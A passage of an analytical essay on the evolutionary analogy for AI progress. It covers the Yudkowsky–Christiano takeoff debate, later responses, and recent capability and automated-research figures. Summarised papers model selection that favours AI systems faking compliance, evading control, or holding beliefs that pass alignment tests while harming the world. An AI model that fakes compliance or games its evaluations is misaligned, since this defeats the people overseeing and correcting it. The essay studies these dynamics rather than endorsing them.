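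The exact match between behaviour and reward depends on the extreme assumptions that all copies face the same outcome and that one wrong choice removes a copy completely. If the outcome is common to all copies in only half of the generations and otherwise varies between copies, the best share of copies doing the task rises from 80% to 88%. If the outcome always varies between copies, every copy should do the task. Brennan and colleagues tested some of their predictions on small neural networks, but say that these experiments don't establish that deployed language models work the same way.

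### Service to humans as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would preserve AI behaviour that helps people but slows the AI's own replication. General benefits to humanity are not enough to preserve it. If people become richer and run more AI systems of every kind, AI lineages that never helped share the gain without slowing their own replication, as non-helpers do in a population of helpers.

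Lo and Zhao answer that helping can work as insurance. Copies of a model have the same parameters and often the same infrastructure, so one failure can stop them all. If people then restore the copies that helped them, a line with some helpful copies recovers faster. As an invented example, suppose that in four generations out of five, a selfish copy leaves 2 successors and a helpful one leaves 1.5. In the fifth, all the copies fail, and people restore every helpful copy but only a tenth of the selfish ones. In the long run, an entirely selfish line grows by about 10% per generation, an entirely helpful one by 38%, and one with 71% helpful copies by 40%. But if people can't tell the copies apart and restore 55% of each, the selfish line grows by 54% and the helpful one by only 23%.

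Helping therefore disappears in the model if people judge too inaccurately which copies helped, or if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves. Human judgement can also get worse, because checking which systems deserve restoration takes effort, and when everyone benefits equally from the result, selection favours people who leave the checking to others. Even where some helping survives, it may be too little to prevent human decline.

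Strict control isn't a complete solution either. Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, weak penalties leave selfish behaviour profitable, and very strong ones can make faking compliance or evading control more profitable. Their theorems identify which quantities matter, such as how accurately people reward helpful systems, but don't estimate them for present-day AI. Developers now also retrain systems they dislike, which can change behaviour much faster than differences in restoration can.

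### Selection by imperfect tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a population of models, each of which holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value, which is positive if the belief is good for the world and negative if it is bad, and a separate effect on the model's score in an alignment test. Models with higher scores leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has a negative true value, so the word doesn't imply intent.

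If ρ is the correlation between test effect and true value, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

¼ − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

The deceptive share of beliefs starts at 25% when the test is uninformative (ρ = 0) and at about 10% when ρ is 0.8. In the simplest simulation, which Eicher ran 50 times for each setting, selection by an uninformative test raised the share to about 35%. With a perfect test (ρ = 1), the share was zero from the start, because a belief's test effect and true value then always have the same sign. Average test scores hardly differed between these cases, so nobody could have told from the scores alone whether selection had improved the models' true value.

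Stronger selection made the population settle faster but had little effect on where it ended up. Another simulation drew beliefs from three clusters, one centred on deceptive beliefs. When that cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, about 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Selection probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because the other two clusters can also contain beliefs that count as deceptive.

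In the most elaborate simulations, the deceptive share fell significantly without a drop in test scores only when three conditions were combined: evaluators became better at recognising true value, the test questions changed over time, and mutation supplied new beliefs. Real developers can change their tests and retrain a model that fails, but to estimate ρ they would need a measure of a model's true value that doesn't depend on the test.

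## What the rise of humans implies about the speed of AI progress

Natural selection never tested apes for their ability to do science, and Paul Christiano thinks this helps to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. He expects AI to become useful more steadily, because developers choose what they test AI systems for. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the short gap between apes and humans is a sign that AI could improve just as abruptly.

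### Yudkowsky's inference from apes

In a long online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated what the rise of humans implies about the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky begins with how little time natural selection had. Selection can spread only a limited number of new genes in a few million years, yet its changes to an ape's brain eventually allowed people to build nuclear power stations. Selection had improved their brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people.

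Yudkowsky infers that a small addition to some mind designs produces a very large gain in ability. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. An AI system might likewise be unimpressive until developers add one more component.

Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size after 10,000 rounds, whereas at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. He expects a similar threshold for AI systems that improve themselves.

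Human evolution shows that such a gain was possible for a brain like an ape's, but not that every route to general intelligence includes one. Yudkowsky accepts that progress should look "at least somewhat different" when people are aiming at general ability.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano attributes the rapid rise of humans to a change in what selection was improving. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depended on things like finding fruit and coping with rivals, and very little on inventing tools or building on what others knew. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once circumstances changed and these abilities helped individuals reproduce, selection improved them quickly.

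The delay was longer because selection has no foresight and because it acted mainly on individuals, who gained little from sharing what they knew. Humanity's power over the world was a by-product of selection for reproductive fitness.

AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise without a comparable jump. Other features of a technology can still change suddenly. Graphics chips, for instance, got steadily better at drawing video games for years. They suddenly became important to AI when researchers found that they could also train neural networks quickly, but their ability to draw games didn't jump.

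Christiano gives two further reasons to expect steady progress. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have large effects. Large leaps should also be rare in a field where many companies are spending heavily, because those companies will already have made the easy improvements. He attributes the leap in Go with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had worked on.

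The steady progress Christiano expects would still be fast. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. Yudkowsky expects growth of about 5% a year until an AI system suddenly takes over, partly because he thinks regulations will keep earlier systems from transforming the economy.

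Christiano also argues that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the jump from apes to humans. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that intelligence by its nature improves in jumps, and a 50% chance that, if it doesn't, selection's changing targets would still have produced the human jump. Seeing the human jump can then at most double the odds that intelligence by its nature improves in jumps, from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%. If that second chance were 10% instead of 50%, the probability could rise to 71%.

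Yudkowsky thinks that theories which explain away inconvenient cases often deserve a low probability. He says Christiano has shown that evolution differs from AI development, but not that this difference makes AI progress smooth. He thinks there may be no intermediate designs that are almost as general as humans and have a tenth of their effect, whatever the process optimises for. He and Christiano disagree about whether the jump came from the particular path natural selection took or from how minds work.

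### Ngo's two tests

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo examines the reply by estimating two probabilities. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes, meaning those that about 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture could produce, would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gives only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more capable.

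The 50% comes from his uncertainty about why other animals have no advanced culture:

| Main reason other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful without better general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness may rise abruptly when other skills become good enough |
| Culture would be useful, but selection did not directly favour it | 45% | Progress may be smoother if developers aim at the right abilities |
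| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without better general and social skills | 15% | Developers may be able to add important skills quickly once others are in place |

Culture might have become useful abruptly because copying became more accurate or because people lived in larger groups. Alternatively, selection might have failed to favour it because a lone speaker has nobody to talk to, and because listeners can be deceived or fail to return a favour. Ngo notes that other kinds of altruism have overcome similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives. He still considers selection's failure to favour culture the most likely explanation, because he can imagine breeders producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills in a few thousand years. Human infants learn language remarkably easily, which supports the complexity explanation because this ease may depend on general abilities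 that took much longer to evolve.

A commenter calculated that if Christiano's reply needs a "yes" to both questions, it has only a 15% chance of being right (0.5 × 0.3, if the answers are independent). Ngo nevertheless became only slightly more confident that AI would improve very fast. He was evaluating an objection to an objection to one piece of evidence, and at each step he became less sure that the argument still addressed the right question. The original inference could also be unsound even if Christiano's reply fails.

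A thought experiment clarifies the disagreement about evolution: people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, generation after generation, until the monkeys build one. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys would progress much more smoothly than our ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking that their progress would be about as abrupt. No one can run the experiment, and the fossil record covers only a process that selected for something else.

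### What developers might miss

Ngo doubts that developers will pursue every simple, powerful change, because whole fields sometimes dismiss good ideas for years. A late discovery could have a larger effect now than in the past. Researchers used to write a lot of specialised knowledge into their programs by hand, which partly made up for weak computers. They now look for general methods that use huge amounts of computing. If such a method arrives late, there may already be enough computing for it to produce a large jump at once.

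Ngo uses the term "capabilities misspecification" for the problem of abilities that developers want but can't specify in training. Good judgement about which scientific projects to pursue may be an example, since it can take years to find out whether a project was worthwhile. Such an ability might improve only as a side effect of other training. The ability of many AI systems to work together could be similarly hard to specify.

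In the comments on Ngo's essay, one reader answers that Christiano could be right even if developers are bad at optimising, because what matters is what they optimise for. He compares this to a physics student who eventually needs abstract algebra and learns it much faster than a beginner would. The student's skill in algebra jumps, but his ability in physics rises smoothly because that is what he was studying. Likewise, selection did not optimise for culture because culture was never its target, not because it optimised badly. Developers who keep judging AI by its usefulness should therefore get smoother progress in usefulness, even if they are clumsy. The reader adds that clumsier researchers might cause fewer jumps, since large jumps such as nuclear weapons came from deep understanding.

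This answer is right about the cause Christiano identified, but a constant target removes only that source of jumps. If a system needs five components and does nothing useful with four, its usefulness will jump when the fifth is ready, even if people have been aiming for usefulness all along. Ngo mentions one reason such jumps may be less common in AI than in animals. People can supply whatever an AI system lacks, so a program that writes good code but plans badly is useful to a programmer who plans well. An animal can't borrow abilities in this way, and has to do everything it needs to survive.

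### Learning that used to disappear

Pope thinks a different feature of evolution explains the human jump. Nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Selection then makes one small change to the species' genes, and the next generation starts learning from the beginning. Culture let humans pass some of what they learned to the next generation.

Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain updates itself only twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. If people pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This treats one brain update and one generation of selection as equally informative, so the figure is very rough. (Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better.)

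According to Pope, AI developers have no comparable waste to recover. To create it, they would have to train millions of models for billions of steps each, delete them, and keep only a slight adjustment to the starting settings. In practice, they spend most of their computing on a single large training run. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each uses much more computing than the last. If every model used four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only a third as much as the newest one. Even perfect reuse of their training would therefore save little compared with a 100,000-fold gain.

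Pope also denies that a small change to the brain gave humans their wide range of abilities. He credits the growing stock of knowledge that each generation could learn from, and concludes that AI systems shouldn't suddenly become more general without new training data. *New report* (2013), Yudkowsky's outline of a paper on machine intelligence, had already listed the question of how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual humans being smarter, and how much from a one-time gain when knowledge began to accumulate. The more that came from accumulated knowledge, the less the gap shows about sudden improvements in the design of a mind.

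### Doubts about the cause

Jan Kulveit objects in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* that animals already had many ways to pass on useful information without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers' hormones affect their unborn young, and beavers leave dams to later generations. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same. If keeping more of what parents learned would have brought such enormous benefits, it is strange that no other species did so.

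One possible answer is that these channels carry the wrong kind of information, since a dam or a hormone can't convey instructions for smelting copper. Another comes from Boyd and Richerson's model, in which the ability to imitate brings little benefit while imitators are rare, so a large potential gain could remain out of reach for a long time. Neither answer shows that accumulated learning was the main cause in humans.

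Kulveit suggests that culture may have mattered more as a new search process than as a way to store learning. Ideas spread, changed and competed across many brains at once, and this search discovered things like fire, trade and symbolic language. To illustrate the difference, Kulveit imagines a world where anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Our ancestors might have been able to remember and teach the string long before anyone found it. If human history was like this, AI systems might also improve suddenly when someone finds the right idea, even if no learning is being wasted.

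It is hard to tell from present-day humans whether a new brain design or the start of cultural learning caused the rise of humans. Children absorb far more knowledge than young chimpanzees do, but much of that ability may have come from thousands of generations of selection in cultural surroundings, which would make it a result of culture rather than its original cause. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, independently in several parts of the world. A new brain design can't easily explain such a long delay. The start of cultural learning doesn't explain it either, unless knowledge grew very slowly at first or its growth depended on something else, such as a better climate.

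Pope claims more than his explanation supports when he says that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress. If civilisation had developed gradually over ten million years, people would surely have taken this as some evidence that AI would develop gradually too. By the same reasoning, the sudden rise of civilisation must be at least slight evidence for sudden AI progress, unless we are certain that its cause doesn't apply to AI. Since the cause is uncertain, we should treat the history as weak evidence.

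Kulveit also disputes the claim that AI wastes little. If you explain something new to a chatbot and then open a new conversation, it won't normally know what you told it. Developers can reduce this loss by letting a model keep notes, or by training its successors on records of earlier conversations. But a model used by millions of people still encounters a great deal that it doesn't learn from. This is probably the closest parallel in today's AI to the learning that animals lose when they die.

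### Broad trends and sudden jumps

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. A later update, with data to September 2026, gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

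| Model | Date | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Progress on single tests has been far less even. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation measured 30.2% in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). On the same day as the September result, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context.

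A steady improvement in basic skill can produce jumps like these. In the earlier example of 20 choices that must all be right, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per choice it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. Scores on a test whose tasks are similarly difficult will therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. An index that combines easy and hard tests rises more evenly, because scores on different tests rise quickly at different times.

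The pattern fits Christiano's distinction between broad usefulness, which developers aim for, and narrower measures, which can change abruptly. But Epoch's index measures test performance rather than usefulness, and combining many results hides jumps in individual abilities. An extra point on the index also has no fixed value to users, so the index could rise steadily while what people can do with AI changes suddenly.

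Revenue tracks usefulness more closely, and Christiano suggested it as a possible measure in 2021. He guessed that a coding assistant like OpenAI's Codex might quickly reach somewhat less than $10 million a year in revenue and then double annually. OpenAI's annualised revenue across all its products grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). That growth was very fast, but the business was already large. Yudkowsky had warned that revenue can understate how useful a product is, because competition may keep prices low.

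These figures are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than they seem. He expected the decisive jump to come at a threshold that no system had yet crossed, and in 2021 he wouldn't have been very surprised to see Codex either stagnate for five years or leap ahead in two. A steady trend so far is compatible with that view, but it slightly favours Christiano, because he predicted gradual gains while Yudkowsky's view allowed for many outcomes.

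### AI that does AI research

Apes could not redesign their own brains, and people still can't. AI systems can help design their successors, so AI research could speed up in a way that has no counterpart in human evolution. Pope considers this one of two realistic routes to very fast progress. The other is AI that gathers its own training data, for instance by running biology experiments and learning from the results. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than the previous one.

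But both routes resemble culture, since one generation of systems would improve what the next one learns from. If AI systems could do everything a human researcher does, developers could run many copies of them at high speed. This might speed up research by a factor of two or a thousand, depending on other limits, such as the time and computing power that experiments need.

Christiano expects AI to take over AI research gradually. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he imagines AI making the whole field twice as fast, then doubling its speed again six months later, and again three months after that. If successive doublings took 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, they would all happen within 24 months. Something would stop the process long before then, but the example shows that a smooth curve can end in extremely rapid change. Christiano adds that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people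 refused to use capable AI for research and then changed their minds.

Even a steady rise in the share of research that AI does could have sudden effects. Suppose AI does its share of the work in no time, and people do the rest at their usual pace:

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of research compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

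Going from 0% to 50% of the work automated only doubles the speed, but going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Christiano expects people to be making only modest contributions by the time AI replaces them completely, so replacing them would cause no jump in speed. That would be right if AI could already do their remaining tasks almost as well. But if a few tasks still depended on people, automating them could remove a severe bottleneck.

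In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and leading work doesn't mean doing all of it. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

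Epoch's index rose about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, close to the earlier trend. Any acceleration from automated research would take time to appear in the index, because developers did much of the work on the models released by September 2026 before AI was leading a substantial share of such work.
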